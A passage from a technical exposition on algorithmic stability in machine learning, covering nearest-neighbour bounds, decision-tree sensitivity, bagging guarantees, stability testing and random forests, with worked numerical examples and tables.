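| 5 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 5% | 0.38 | 0.011 |
| 11 | 0.199 | 0.207 | 0.8% | 0.16 | 0.009 |

With 11 neighbours, the training error is close to the true error, which is close to the best possible error of 0.2. In this example, the share of deletions that change the prediction at a new house is k/n times the share that change it at the deleted house. For 11 neighbours, that is about 9 in a million.

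These figures depend on knowing the noise. A guarantee for every source of data must also cover labels that are coin flips, where near-ties in the vote are common. In that setting, Bousquet and Elisseeff bound the hypothesis stability by (4/n)√(k/2π). For 101 neighbours this is 16/n, which is smaller than 101/n, the chance that the deleted example was among the neighbours. But it is larger than the 1/n for a single neighbour, and the typical error allowed for the leave-one-out estimate rises from 0.019 to 0.07. They remark that this is counterintuitive, since a vote among many neighbours ought to be less sensitive to noise.

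Uniform stability does not help either. For one neighbour, β is 1 at every sample size, because some input always has the deleted example as its nearest neighbour. If the output is the share of yes votes among k neighbours, one deletion can change it by 1/k. To meet the 2002 theorem's 1/n standard, k would have to be a fixed fraction of the sample.

### Results from the 1970s

Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, studied k-local rules, which label a new input using only that input and its k closest training examples. They proved that, for every data distribution, the average squared difference between the true error and the leave-one-out error is at most a constant divided by n, where the constant depends only on k and the number of possible labels. According to Bousquet and Elisseeff, the quantity that controls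 this bound is the one Kearns and Ron named hypothesis stability two decades later.

Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates*, quote the Rogers–Wagner bound as (0.25 + 6k)/n + 4k/n². For one neighbour and 10,000 examples, it allows a typical error of 0.025. They compare the leave-one-out error with a holdout estimate, computed by fitting the rule without s of the examples and testing it on those s. Their bound on the average squared error of the holdout estimate is 1/(2s) + 2sk/n. A larger s reduces the first term but raises the second, because the tested model then differs more from the one fitted on all the data. For the same k and n, the bound is smallest at s = 50, where it still allows a typical error of 0.14.

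Devroye and Wagner also replaced Chebyshev's inequality with exponential bounds. Only so many points can share one nearest neighbour: two on a line and six in a plane. Let γ be this maximum. If we add m fresh examples to the sample, they can become nearest neighbours of at most (γ + 2)m points, and when m is small compared with n, nearly all predictions stay as they were. From this, they derive

$$P\big(|R - R_{\text{loo}}| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/18} + 6e^{-n\varepsilon^3/(108k(\gamma+2))}.$$

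For one neighbour in the plane, a margin of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this bound requires about 4 million examples, whereas the 2002 inequality for the leave-one-out error requires 7,000. If δ is one in a million, this bound requires 13.5 million examples and the 2002 inequality requires 350 million. *Distribution free performance bounds for potential function rules* (Devroye and Wagner, 1979), published the same year, extended the approach to rules that weight each training example's vote according to its distance from the new input.

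Their bound for the training error is weaker. For two labels and k neighbours, it limits the average squared gap to twice the leave-one-out bound plus 8/√(2πk), and this last term shrinks as k grows but does not depend on n. The bound guarantees a typical gap below 0.1 for every source of data only with more than 100,000 neighbours, although 11 are enough for the clerk's labels.

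## One decision tree and the average of many refitted trees

A decision tree, like the nearest-neighbour rule, predicts from similar training cases. A new house passes through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a leaf, the end of a branch, and the tree predicts the average outcome, or the most common label, of the training houses in that leaf. The analyst decides in advance what counts as similar for nearest neighbours, but a tree-growing algorithm works this out from the training outcomes. Changing one house's outcome can therefore change the predictions for houses nothing like it.

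### How one record can change a tree

The usual algorithm grows a tree from the top. It tries every input and every threshold, as in "is the floor area above 100 square metres?", and keeps the question that leaves the smallest total error when each of the two resulting groups gets its own prediction. It then repeats the search within each group until the groups are small or no question helps. The algorithm is greedy, meaning that it takes the best question at each step and never revises earlier choices. With 500 examples and 40 numerical inputs, there are up to 19,960 candidates for the first question, so the second-best question often has nearly the same error as the best.

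Suppose a town taxes some of its houses and we have 100 records.

| Houses | Number | Taxed |
|---|---|---|
| Large and new | 40 | 40 |
| Large and old | 11 | 6 |
| Small and new | 10 | 5 |
| Small and old | 39 | 0 |

Splitting first on size and predicting "taxed" for large houses gives 10 errors, while splitting first on age and predicting "taxed" for new houses gives 11. The algorithm therefore splits on size, and it stops there because no second split reduces the errors.

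Suppose we now replace one of the taxed large old houses with an untaxed one. Splitting on size gives 11 errors and splitting on age gives 10, so the algorithm asks about age instead, and again it stops. Each tree makes 10 errors on its own sample, and their true errors are about the same. But the two trees disagree about every large old house and every small new one, about a fifth of the town's houses. In a deeper tree the change would also affect the later questions, because the algorithm would choose them all using different groups of houses.

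Arsov, Pavlovski and Kocarev (2019), in *Stability of Decision Trees and Logistic Regression*, bound the hypothesis stability of a tree. They argue that if the tree has v leaves, deleting a training example changes the loss at a new example with probability at most 1/v, so deeper trees are more stable. In their proof, they count only the new examples that land in the deleted example's leaf. That would be right if the analyst had fixed the tree's questions before seeing the data, but deleting an example can also change the questions, as in the case above.

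### Measured changes in trees

Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, measured how often trees change their predictions. Their data come from interviews with relatives of people who died without a full autopsy, and the task is to assign each death to one of five groups of causes. They trained on 6,115 deaths and tested on 1,726 from Dar es Salaam.

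Deleting one training record changed the tree's predicted cause of death in 0.2% of cases, while refitting the tree on a bootstrap resample changed it in 31.7%. The resample consists of 6,115 draws with replacement from the training records, so some records appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all.

Trees can also differ in form but make the same predictions, as McTavish and colleagues found when predicting reoffending. Edelhertz and colleagues listed 5,497 small trees that scored close to the best possible on a set of credit applications, and only 347 of them gave distinct predictions on the test cases. Counting how many questions change from one fit to the next would therefore overstate how much the predictions change.

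### Averaging over resamples

Leo Breiman proposed bagging in 1996 as a way to steady algorithms like this one. It works with any algorithm that returns a number:

1. Draw a resample from the training data. Breiman drew n examples with replacement. In subbagging, the resample is a random subset, often half of the data.
2. Fit the algorithm to the resample as if it were the whole data set.
3. Repeat both steps many times. Fifty is a common number.
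4. To predict for a new input, average the predictions of all the fitted models.

If each tree predicts 1 for "taxed" and 0 for "untaxed", the average is the share of trees that predict "taxed", which serves as a score.

If we fit one-question trees to resamples of 50 from the 100 tax records, about 59% of the trees use the size question, so the average prediction for a large old house is 0.59. After the replacement, more trees use the age question and the average is 0.41. The single tree's prediction for this house goes from 1 to 0, while the average moves by 0.17.

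Bagging replaces the single tree with a collection of trees that have different splits, and each of them is as sensitive to its own training data as a tree fitted alone. Turney's engineers would therefore have many conflicting explanations instead of one.

### A threshold at its most unstable point

Bühlmann and Yu (2002), in *Analyzing Bagging*, explain the benefit with a simple rule that predicts 1 if the sample average is at most some number x, and 0 otherwise. A question in a tree behaves similarly, because its answer for a given house depends on a threshold computed from the data.

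In the worst case, x equals the true average. The sample average is then equally likely to fall on either side of x, so the prediction is 0 or 1 with equal probability and has variance 1/4 however large the sample.

Suppose the sample average is Z standard errors above the true average. The averages of the resamples scatter around the sample average about as widely as sample averages scatter around the true one, so the share of resamples whose average is at most x is Φ(−Z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Since Z is itself standard normal, this share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Its variance is therefore 1/12, a third of the variance without bagging.

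The prediction is steadier but still varies a great deal. The table compares the two rules for 500 normally distributed observations, using large-sample approximations. Half-size resamples without replacement give the same figures as the bootstrap.

| At the unstable point | Single rule | Bagged rule |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from sample to sample | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| Average difference between two teams with separate samples | 0.50 | 0.33 |
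| Average change when one observation is deleted | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| Root-mean-square change when one observation is deleted | 0.12 | 0.014 |

Deleting an observation hardly ever changes the single rule's prediction, but when it does, the prediction flips between 0 and 1. Bagging replaces these rare jumps with small changes at nearly every deletion. The average change falls only a little, while the root-mean-square change, which gives more weight to large changes, falls by a factor of nine.

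Bühlmann and Yu call a predictor stable at an input if its prediction settles on a fixed value as the sample grows. This condition concerns variation from sample to sample, and both the single rule and the bagged rule fail it at the input considered here. Bagging lowers the mean squared error whenever x is within 2.3 standard errors of the true average. It has no effect if the algorithm returns the average of the data, and it helps very little for predictors that bend at a threshold without jumping.

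Averaging helps trees more because the best threshold for a question is hard to locate. The error in the estimated threshold shrinks with the cube root of n, so halving it takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for a sample mean. Predictions near the threshold therefore remain unstable at larger sample sizes.

### A guarantee for every algorithm

Soloff, Barber and Willett proved that bagging limits deletion sensitivity whatever the base algorithm, the algorithm that bagging refits. Suppose its predictions lie between 0 and 1, and let p be the probability that a given training point appears in a resample. For subbagging, p is the resample size divided by n. Then for every data set and every input, at most a share δ of the n possible deletions moves the bagged prediction by more than ε, provided that

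$$\delta\varepsilon^2 \ge \frac{1}{4(n-1)}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With n = 500 and half-size resamples, the right-hand side is 1/1996. Setting δ to 0.05 gives ε = 0.10, so at most 25 of the 500 deletions can change any given prediction by more than about 0.10. The theorem doesn't require the data to be independent or the new input to resemble the training inputs.

The proof starts from the fact that bagging without point i means averaging over the resamples that happen to miss it. The two averages use the same fitted models, so no refitting comes into the comparison. Let $g$ be the prediction at $x$ from a random resample, and let $u_i$ be 1 if the resample misses point i and 0 otherwise. The bagged prediction $f(x)$ is the average of $g$, and

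$$f_{-i}(x) - f(x) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g, u_i)}{1-p}.$$

A deletion therefore matters only as far as the absence of that point is correlated with the prediction. Suppose first that each point enters a resample independently of the others. The $u_i$ are then uncorrelated, and the squared correlations of $g$ with uncorrelated variables cannot add up to more than 1. Each $u_i$ has variance p(1 − p), and $g$ has variance at most 1/4 because it lies between 0 and 1. Together these give

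$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x)-f_{-i}(x)\big)^2 \le \frac{1}{4n}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

When resamples have a fixed size, including one point makes the others slightly less likely to be included, which replaces n by n − 1. The theorem follows because the average on the left would exceed δε² if more than a fraction δ of the deletions moved the prediction by more than ε. A few points can have a large influence on a prediction, but most of the 500 cannot.

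For the worst deletion, the theorem implies only that a prediction moves by at most p, which is 0.5 here. A base algorithm that memorises its training points reaches that limit, so the worst deletion can move a prediction by much more than 0.10.

For predictions on another scale, ε scales with their range. If house prices lie between 0 and €500,000, an ε of 0.10 becomes €50,000. Soloff and colleagues prove a sharper version that replaces the range with twice the standard deviation of the predictions across resamples. If the trees' predictions for one house have a standard deviation of €20,000, at most 5% of deletions move their average by more than about €4,000.

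They tested the theorem on simulated data with 500 examples and 40 inputs, growing regression trees up to 50 levels deep. They deleted each example in turn and recorded how far the prediction at a new input moved. A single tree was far less stable than the guarantee requires. The average of 10,000 trees grown on half-size resamples (subbagging) met the guarantee, as the theorem predicts. They also tried logistic regression, a linear method for yes-or-no outcomes, with 200 inputs. It was unstable with 500 examples and stable with 1,000. Subbagging the 1,000 examples was about as stable as one fit to all of them, even though each resample had only 500 examples, a size at which a single fit was unstable.

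The bound cannot be made much tighter without assumptions about the base algorithm. Soloff and colleagues construct a base algorithm that predicts 1 if the share of 1s in its resample exceeds a cut-off, much like Bühlmann and Yu's rule. With n = 500 and half-size resamples, slightly more than 5% of deletions move its bagged prediction by about 0.075, compared with the theorem's limit of 0.10.

All of this assumes an average over every possible resample. With 10,000 random resamples, the theorem's tolerance rises from 0.10 to 0.13, and the share of exceptions from 5% to 10%. With 500 resamples the tolerance is 0.23.

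### Other outputs and other changes to the data

The same argument works for outputs that are lists of numbers or whole functions. *Stability via resampling* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2024) shows that for distances of the ordinary Euclidean kind, the bound depends on how far apart the outputs can be but not on the number of dimensions. One of its examples compares West Germany after reunification with a weighted mix of other countries. Removing Denmark, whose weight is zero, makes the weight of the United States fall from 22% to zero. An analyst can average such weights over resamples, so here bagging makes the model's parameters more stable. Bagging can't do this for the questions in a tree, because there is no average of "is it large?" and "is it new?".

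Barber and Samworth generalise the theorem to any way of averaging and any kind of change to the data. For outputs between 0 and 1, their bound on the average squared change depends on the averaging procedure and the change to the data, but not on the base algorithm. For bagging and a single deletion, it reduces to the bound above.

Barber and Samworth also study averaging an algorithm's output over copies of the data with random noise added, which protects against corrupted values. Suppose the data are 500 numbers between −1 and 1, one is replaced at random by another number in that range, and the noise is normal with standard deviation 2. The root-mean-square change in the averaged output is then at most 0.03. But noise that large would hide most of what the data contain, and they leave open how far averaging moves an algorithm from its original output.

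They compare their bound with one that follows from a privacy guarantee. For half-size resamples, the privacy guarantee bounds the average squared change by 0.25 for every n, while their own bound is 0.0005 for n = 500. The privacy bound is looser because it allows every point to have the largest possible influence, even though the points' total influence is limited.

### Which generalisation bounds apply

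The theorem concerns a fixed input and a random deletion, so it gives out-of-sample stability. If the loss is the absolute difference between prediction and outcome, half-size subbagging has hypothesis stability of at most about 1/(2√n) for every base algorithm. Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound then implies that, with 10,000 examples, the leave-one-out error is typically within 0.12 of the true error. This guarantee is much weaker than the 0.019 for one nearest neighbour, but it covers algorithms that nobody has analysed.

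The relevant results for the training error are older. *Bagging Regularizes* (Poggio and colleagues, 2002) compares the stabilising effect of bagging with that of ridge regression, and includes a version of the fact that one deletion moves a prediction by at most p. If the resample size k stays fixed as n grows, this limit is k/n. Bagging then has uniform stability of order 1/n, as ridge regression with a fixed penalty does, and the 2002 theorem of Bousquet and Elisseeff applies. With 10,000 examples, resamples of 10, δ = 0.05 and a loss between 0 and 1, the theorem's margin over the training error is 0.50.

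Elisseeff and colleagues (2005) showed that if the base algorithm has hypothesis stability β on samples of size m, subbagging with samples of size m from n data points has hypothesis stability at most (m/n)β, apart from the Lipschitz constant. The bound is useful when the base algorithm is already stable. One nearest neighbour has β = 1/m, so its subbagged version has at most 1/n, the same as the rule fitted once to all the data.

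For a base algorithm with no stability, β can be 1 and the limit is p. With 10,000 examples, their result gives a limit of 0.01 only if the resamples are as small as 100 examples. The theorem of Soloff and colleagues gives 0.005 with resamples of 5,000 examples, so each tree can learn from far more data.

Small resamples have the advantage that replacing one training example can move a prediction by at most 0.01. Feldman and Vondrak's bound on the mean squared gap therefore applies, and the training error is typically within 0.042 of the true error. This holds for every base algorithm, but each model is trained on only 1% of the data.

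### Two teams with separate samples

A limit on deletion sensitivity also limits sample-to-sample variation, through the Efron–Stein inequality. If the training examples are independent, the variance of a prediction from sample to sample is at most the sum, over the n training points, of the expected squared change when that point is deleted. Under the theorem this sum is at most about

$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

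For half-size resamples, this bound on the variance is 1/4, which is the largest variance a quantity between 0 and 1 can have. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out two teams getting completely different predictions from separate samples, however much data each has. A plain average avoids this because deleting one data point changes it by order 1/n, so the squares of the n changes add up to order 1/n. The theorem allows changes of order 1/√n, whose squares add up to a constant.

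Bühlmann and Yu's rule comes close to this case. At its unstable point, the squared deletion effects of the bagged rule add up to 0.092 on average, and its variance is 0.083. The effect of each deletion goes to zero as the sample grows, but the difference between the two teams does not shrink.

Smaller resamples tighten the limit. The table gives the guarantees for 10,000 examples and any base algorithm with predictions between 0 and 1.

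| Share of the data in each resample | Root-mean-square change, one deletion | Largest change, one deletion | Standard deviation from sample to sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.0017 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

These are upper limits, and real algorithms are often more stable. For the trees that assign causes of death, Edelhertz and colleagues found that subbagging with half-size resamples reduced the share of predictions that change under a bootstrap resample from 31.7% to 12.5%.

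Resampling is less effective against groups of influential records than against single ones. A half-size resample leaves out a given record half the time, but leaves out all of a given ten records only about one time in a thousand. If ten similar outliers together determine a prediction, nearly every tree will be trained on at least one of them.

Edelhertz and colleagues also tried averaging without resampling. They listed the trees that scored close to the best, grouped those with similar predictions and averaged over the groups. When they deleted many records at once from the credit data, this worked as well as subbagging, and both methods reduced the share of changed predictions from 4.1% to 0.5%. On a synthetic data set they built to favour the new method, it cut the share from 27.5% to 8.0%, but subbagging cut it to 3.3%.

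### From scores to labels

The theorem covers averaged scores, but many users want a label. They usually get one by picking the class with the highest score, which can undo the stability. In the tax example, replacing one record moved the score of a large old house only from 0.59 to 0.41, but this changed the majority vote from "taxed" to "untaxed", just as the single tree's prediction had changed.

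Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, propose returning more than one label when the scores are nearly tied. The argmax is the option with the highest score. Their rule includes a label if moving the list of scores by less than a distance ε would put that label first by a margin of ε/√2. With two classes, it returns both labels when their scores differ by less than ε/√2, which is about 0.035 for ε = 0.05. If two lists of scores are less than ε apart, their sets of labels always share at least one label.

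They tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, with a neural network and 60,000 training pictures. For each of 10,000 test pictures, they deleted 500 training pictures, one at a time, and measured the share of deletions for which the old and new answers had no label in common. The second column gives the largest share for any test picture.

| Method | Worst picture | Correct single label | Average number of labels |
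|---|---|---|---|
| One network, highest score | 100% | 87.9% | 1 |
| One network, inflated argmax | 100% | 87.3% | 1.015 |
| Subbagging, highest score | 96.6% | 89.3% | 1 |
| Subbagging, inflated argmax | 0% | 88.6% | 1.018 |

Subbagging greatly reduced the number of unstable pictures, but it hardly helped the worst one. Without subbagging, the inflated argmax didn't help the worst picture either, because a single network's scores can change by more than ε. Using both removed every contradiction and still returned one label for nearly all pictures.

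For an average over all possible resamples, the theory limits such contradictions to 0.6% of deletions for any picture. For the 1,000 resamples in the experiment, an extra term raises the limit above 100%. The experiment found no such contradictions, which is much better than the theory guarantees.

Edelhertz and colleagues traced part of the remaining instability to the random choice of resamples. Under single deletions, subbagging raised the share of the cause-of-death tree's predictions that changed from 0.2% to 1.3%. When they subbagged another stable classifier twice on identical data, the two runs disagreed nearly as much as they did after a deletion. Each finite set of resamples gives a slightly different average, which is enough to flip a label when two scores are almost equal. Increasing the number of resamples from 500 to 2,500 did not help the worst test case.

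Adding the inflated argmax also reduced the instability to nearly zero in most of their experiments, but Soloff and colleagues treat the answers "coat" and "coat or dress" as fully consistent. Edelhertz and colleagues found much less improvement under a stricter measure that also penalises differences between overlapping sets.

### Testing an algorithm for stability

*Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (Kim and Barber, 2021) shows that checking whether an algorithm is stable with a black-box test takes far more data than analysts usually have. An analyst therefore usually cannot rely on such a test to decide whether to use bagging. In the paper, an algorithm is stable for a given source of data and sample size n if deleting one training example moves the prediction at a new input by more than ε with probability at most δ. A black-box test can run the algorithm any number of times,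 on resampled or invented data, but cannot use knowledge of how the algorithm works.

Suppose the analyst has N labelled examples and wants at most a 5% risk of certifying an unstable algorithm, whatever the algorithm and the source of data. The probability of certifying an algorithm that really is stable is then at most

$$0.05 \times (1-\delta)^{-N/n}.$$

For δ = 0.05 and N = n, this is 5.3%, barely better than ignoring the data and certifying 5% of algorithms at random. With ten times as much data, it is 8.4%. An 80% chance of certifying a stable algorithm requires at least 54 times as much data as the algorithm trains on, or about 27,000 examples for n = 500.

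A simple test comes close to this limit. The analyst splits the data into separate samples of size n, fits the algorithm to each sample with and without one example, and compares the two predictions at a new input. If the predictions differ by at most ε in all of 59 samples, the analyst can certify stability, because an algorithm that fails the condition would pass all 59 comparisons less than 5% of the time.

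Refitting the algorithm thousands of times to resamples of the same 500 examples cannot show how it responds to kinds of examples missing from those 500. The algorithm may be unstable when trained on a kind of example that makes up a few percent of the source but is absent from the sample. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (2024) shows, in an extension to tests with limited computing power, that this problem remains even if the test can read the formula of every fitted model.

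Subbagging needs no such test, because its bound depends on the sample size, the resample size and the range of the predictions, all of which the analyst knows.

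## Random forests: stable at new inputs, unstable at their own training points

Bagged trees tend to resemble one another because they are grown by choosing the best splits on overlapping resamples. If one input variable is clearly the most useful, nearly all of the trees split on it first. Averaging similar trees removes little of their variation, so Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, made the trees less alike by restricting the splits that could be chosen.

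To split a node, a random forest draws a random subset of the input variables and looks for the best split using only those. For numerical outcomes, the subset is usually a third of the variables. Otherwise, the algorithm works like bagging with bootstrap resamples. The trees usually grow until each leaf holds between one and five examples, and when the outcomes are labels, the trees often decide the prediction by majority vote.

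In the example of the taxed houses, suppose each tree can split only once, on one randomly chosen input. Half of the trees split on size and half on age, whatever the data. The average prediction for a large old house is 0.50, and it is still 0.50 after we replace one taxed large old house with an untaxed one. With bagging alone, the same replacement moved the average from 0.59 to 0.41.

Choosing an input at random does no harm here because the two inputs are almost equally useful. If the records had 98 more columns unrelated to the tax, 98% of the trees would split on a useless column.

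### How variance falls with the number of trees

Let σ² be the variance of one tree's prediction at some input, over new samples and new random choices, and let ρ be the correlation between the predictions of two trees grown on the same sample. The variance of an average of B predictions is the sum of their B variances and B(B − 1) covariances, divided by B². Each covariance is ρσ², so the forest's prediction has variance

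$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{B}.$$

Once we fix the sample, the trees are independent, so their correlation comes entirely from the shared data. The term ρσ² is therefore the sample-to-sample variance that remains with infinitely many trees. The other term comes from the random choices of resamples and inputs, and it vanishes as B grows.

At its most unstable point, Bühlmann and Yu's threshold rule, fitted to one bootstrap resample, has exactly σ² = 0.25 and ρ = 1/3. The table gives the variance of the average of B such rules and the root-mean-square difference between two such averages.

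| Number of rules | Variance | Difference, same sample but new resamples | Difference, separate samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.085 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.0835 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| No limit | 0.0833 | 0 | 0.41 |

Two forests of 1,000 trees grown on the same data with different random choices may have no trees in common, yet their predictions differ by only about 0.02 even at this extreme input. If two teams use separate samples, their predictions still differ by about 0.41, and adding trees won't bring them closer. At less extreme inputs, the difference between the teams' predictions shrinks as their samples grow.

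Breiman proved that a forest's true error approaches a limit as the number of trees grows, so adding trees does not cause overfitting. The limit includes the ρσ² term. Random subsets of inputs can reduce this term by lowering ρ, although they may also raise σ². For example, if ρ falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and σ² rises from 1 to 1.2, the term falls from 0.5 to 0.36.

Breiman measured this trade-off on 208 sonar readings with 60 inputs, varying the number of inputs per split from 1 to 50. The individual trees stopped improving beyond about four inputs per split, but the correlation between them kept rising. The forest's error was lowest with four to eight inputs. In a separate comparison on the same data, a forest misclassified 15.9% of new cases and its individual trees misclassified 31.7%.

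A forest is hard to interpret because it contains hundreds of different trees. To measure how much a forest relies on an input, Breiman shuffled that input's values among examples the trees had not seen and counted how many more of them the forest then got wrong. On a data set about diabetes, this ranked input 2 first, input 8 second and input 6 third. A forest using only input 2 had an error of 29.7%. Adding input 8 lowered the error only to 29.4%, while adding input 6 instead lowered it to 26.4%. Input 8 largely repeats information in input 2, so its high rank does not mean that the forest needs it.

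### Deleting one example, seen from a new input

A bootstrap resample contains a given training example with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 0.632, so about 37% of the trees are trained without it. The average of those trees' predictions is the out-of-bag prediction for that example, and the average loss of these out-of-bag predictions over the training sample is the out-of-bag error. With infinitely many trees, this is essentially the leave-one-out error, except that each tree trains on n draws from the other n − 1 examples rather than n − 1 draws.

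The out-of-bag error requires no refitting, whereas leaving out each of 10,000 examples in turn would require fitting 10,000 more forests. Breiman reports earlier experiments in which the out-of-bag estimate was as accurate as one from a test set of the same size as the training set. It slightly overstates the error of a small forest because it uses only about a third of the trees for each example.

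Wang, Wu and Nettleton (2023), in *Stability of Random Forests and Coverage of Random-Forest Prediction Intervals*, proved that a regression forest's prediction at a new input rarely changes much if we drop the trees that saw a particular example. They start from the theorem of Soloff, Barber and Willett on bagging, which requires predictions within a fixed range. House prices have no fixed upper limit, but every tree predicts an average of training outcomes, so no prediction lies outside the range of the outcomes in the sample. Wang and colleagues apply the theorem to each sample with its own range and then average over samples. For infinitely many trees and a large sample, this gives approximately

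$$P\big(|f(X) - f_{-i}(X)| > \varepsilon\big) \le \frac{1.72}{n\,\varepsilon^2}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j Y_j^2\big].$$

The bound shrinks as n grows only if the largest squared outcome in the sample grows more slowly than n, which holds if Y² has a finite mean. For a forest with a limited number of trees, the proof also assumes that Y² has a light tail, meaning that extreme values are at most about as common as under an exponential distribution.

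Suppose Y² follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that a typical outcome has size 1. With 10,000 examples, the expected largest Y² is 9.8, and a deletion moves the prediction by more than 0.18 with probability at most 5%. With a million examples, that threshold falls to 0.022. The bound for finite forests is much weaker. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 trees, it guarantees a probability of at most 10% only for changes larger than about 4, four times the size of a typical outcome.

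Wang and colleagues expected real forests to be more stable than this, and tested one on data that violate their tail condition. The outcomes followed a standard Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Half of its values lie between −1 and 1, but the largest of 3,000 is typically in the thousands. They grew 1,000 trees on 3,000 examples and compared the full forest with the out-of-bag forest for each example at 1,000 new inputs. For the most influential example, the two forests' predictions differed by at most 0.237 at 95% of the new inputs. The result shows that the tail condition is not necessary for stability. It does not establish how forests behave on heavy-tailed data in general, because the test used one simulated data set whose inputs were nearly exact functions of the outcome.

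The theorem covers regression only, because a majority vote can flip when the share of votes changes only slightly. It also does not imply that forests trained on separate samples make similar predictions, or that the prediction converges as n grows.

Stability at new inputs can be used to guarantee the coverage of prediction intervals. With 999 training examples, a 90% interval is the forest's prediction plus or minus the 900th smallest out-of-bag error. If a deletion moves the prediction by more than ε with probability at most ν, then widening the interval by ε on each side guarantees coverage of at least 90% minus about 2√ν, for a very large forest. Coverage could therefore fall up to about 20 percentage points below 90% when ν is 1%, and up to about 2 points below when ν is 0.01%. Wang and colleagues also prove that the coverage of the unwidened interval approaches exactly 90% as n grows,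 if the distribution of the forest's errors stays smooth. The jackknife+ method needs no stability assumption, but it requires training n more forests and guarantees only 80% coverage for a nominal 90% interval.

### The training error at every sample size

Suppose we grow every tree until each leaf holds a single distinct training example. A tree that has seen example i returns its recorded outcome $y_i$ at $x_i$, and the trees that have not seen it give the out-of-bag prediction. With very many trees,

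$$f(x_i) = 0.632\,y_i + 0.368\,f_{-i}(x_i), \qquad y_i - f(x_i) = 0.368\,\big(y_i - f_{-i}(x_i)\big).$$

The residual at each training example is 0.368 times the out-of-bag residual for the same example, so with squared loss the training error is 13.5% of the out-of-bag error. This holds for any dataset with at least about 100 examples and no repeated inputs. The out-of-bag error is on average the true error of a forest fitted to one example fewer, so the training error is also about 13.5% of the true error.

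Deleting example i changes the forest's prediction at $x_i$ by 63% of the example's out-of-bag error, however large the sample. For least squares with two inputs and 100 examples, the corresponding figure was 2%, and it falls as the sample grows.

If the outcomes are noisy, the out-of-bag error cannot fall to zero, so the gap never closes. The calculation is exact when there is a single input and the outcomes are pure noise with variance 1. A fully grown tree then predicts the outcome of the nearest example in its resample, because it places each threshold halfway between neighbouring examples. The nearest training example is in 63.2% of the resamples, so it has a weight of 63.2% in the forest's prediction. The next nearest has a weight of 23.3%, the third 8.6%, and so on. The table gives root-mean-square changes in the prediction and average squared errors, using large-sample formulas.

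| Training examples | Change at a new input, one deletion | Change at the deleted input | Training error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 1.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 1.46 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0008 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 1.46 |

The covariance formula from the section on linear regression gives the same gap. Raising $y_i$ by one unit raises the prediction at $x_i$ by 0.632, so the gap is 2 × 0.632 = 1.26. With about five examples per leaf, each outcome has a weight of roughly a fifth in its own prediction, so the gap is nearer 0.4. It is larger if the trees' splits fit the noise, and it still does not shrink as n grows.

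Using the training errors to build 90% prediction intervals would make them 37% as wide as they should be. If the noise is normal, the intervals would contain about 45% of new outcomes.

For yes-or-no labels the effect is more extreme. About 63% of the trees are trained on any given example, and all of them vote for its recorded label. With 500 trees, the chance that fewer than half were trained on it is below one in a million, so the training error is almost certainly zero even if many of the labels are wrong.

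Uniform stability cannot give a useful guarantee here, because deleting one training example can move a prediction by up to 63% of the range of the outcomes. With β = 0.63, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, Bousquet and Elisseeff's 2002 theorem gives a margin of about 310 for a loss that cannot exceed 1. CVloo stability fails too, since the change at the deleted point does not go to zero. A sharper theorem would not help, because the gap between training and test error is itself large.

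Soloff and colleagues use an extreme base algorithm to show why their theorem on bagging cannot rule this out. The algorithm predicts 1 at every input in its training sample and 0 everywhere else. With bootstrap resamples, the bagged version predicts 0.632 at each training input and 0 everywhere else. Deleting an example lowers the prediction at its own input from 0.632 to 0 and changes no other prediction. Like the look-up algorithm for house prices, the bagged version passes the out-of-sample test but fails the in-sample test at every training point.

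Stability does justify using the out-of-bag error to estimate the true error. With 10,000 training examples and half-size resamples, the theorem of Soloff and colleagues implies that the leave-one-out error is typically within 0.12 of the true error. With bootstrap resamples and very many trees, under the same assumptions, it implies that the out-of-bag error is typically within 0.14. For the one-input forest, the prediction at a new input changes by at most 1/n on average, as for one nearest neighbour, which reduces the 0.14 to 0.019.

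### Breiman's bound

Breiman's own error bound, for voting forests with very many trees, uses the margin rather than stability. The margin at an example is the share of trees that vote for the right class minus the largest share that vote for any one wrong class, so the forest errs where the margin is negative. The strength s is the average margin over new examples. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of a negative margin is at most the variance of the margin divided by s².

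The variance formula with unlimited trees then applies to the margins. The variance of the forest's margin is at most the average correlation $\bar\rho$ between the trees' margins times the average variance of one tree's margin, which is at most 1 − s². So

$$\text{true error} \le \frac{\bar\rho\,(1-s^2)}{s^2}.$$

Breiman expected the bound to be loose, and an experiment in the same paper shows how loose. The data have ten classes and 1,000 yes-or-no inputs, each carrying very little information. Breiman trained on 1,000 examples and tested on 4,000. The best possible error was 1.0%.

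| Inputs per split | Error of a single tree | Strength | Correlation | Bound | Forest's test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.069 | 0.012 | about 250% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.22 | 0.045 | 87% | 3.0% |
| 25 | 60% | 0.28 | 0.065 | 76% | 2.8% |

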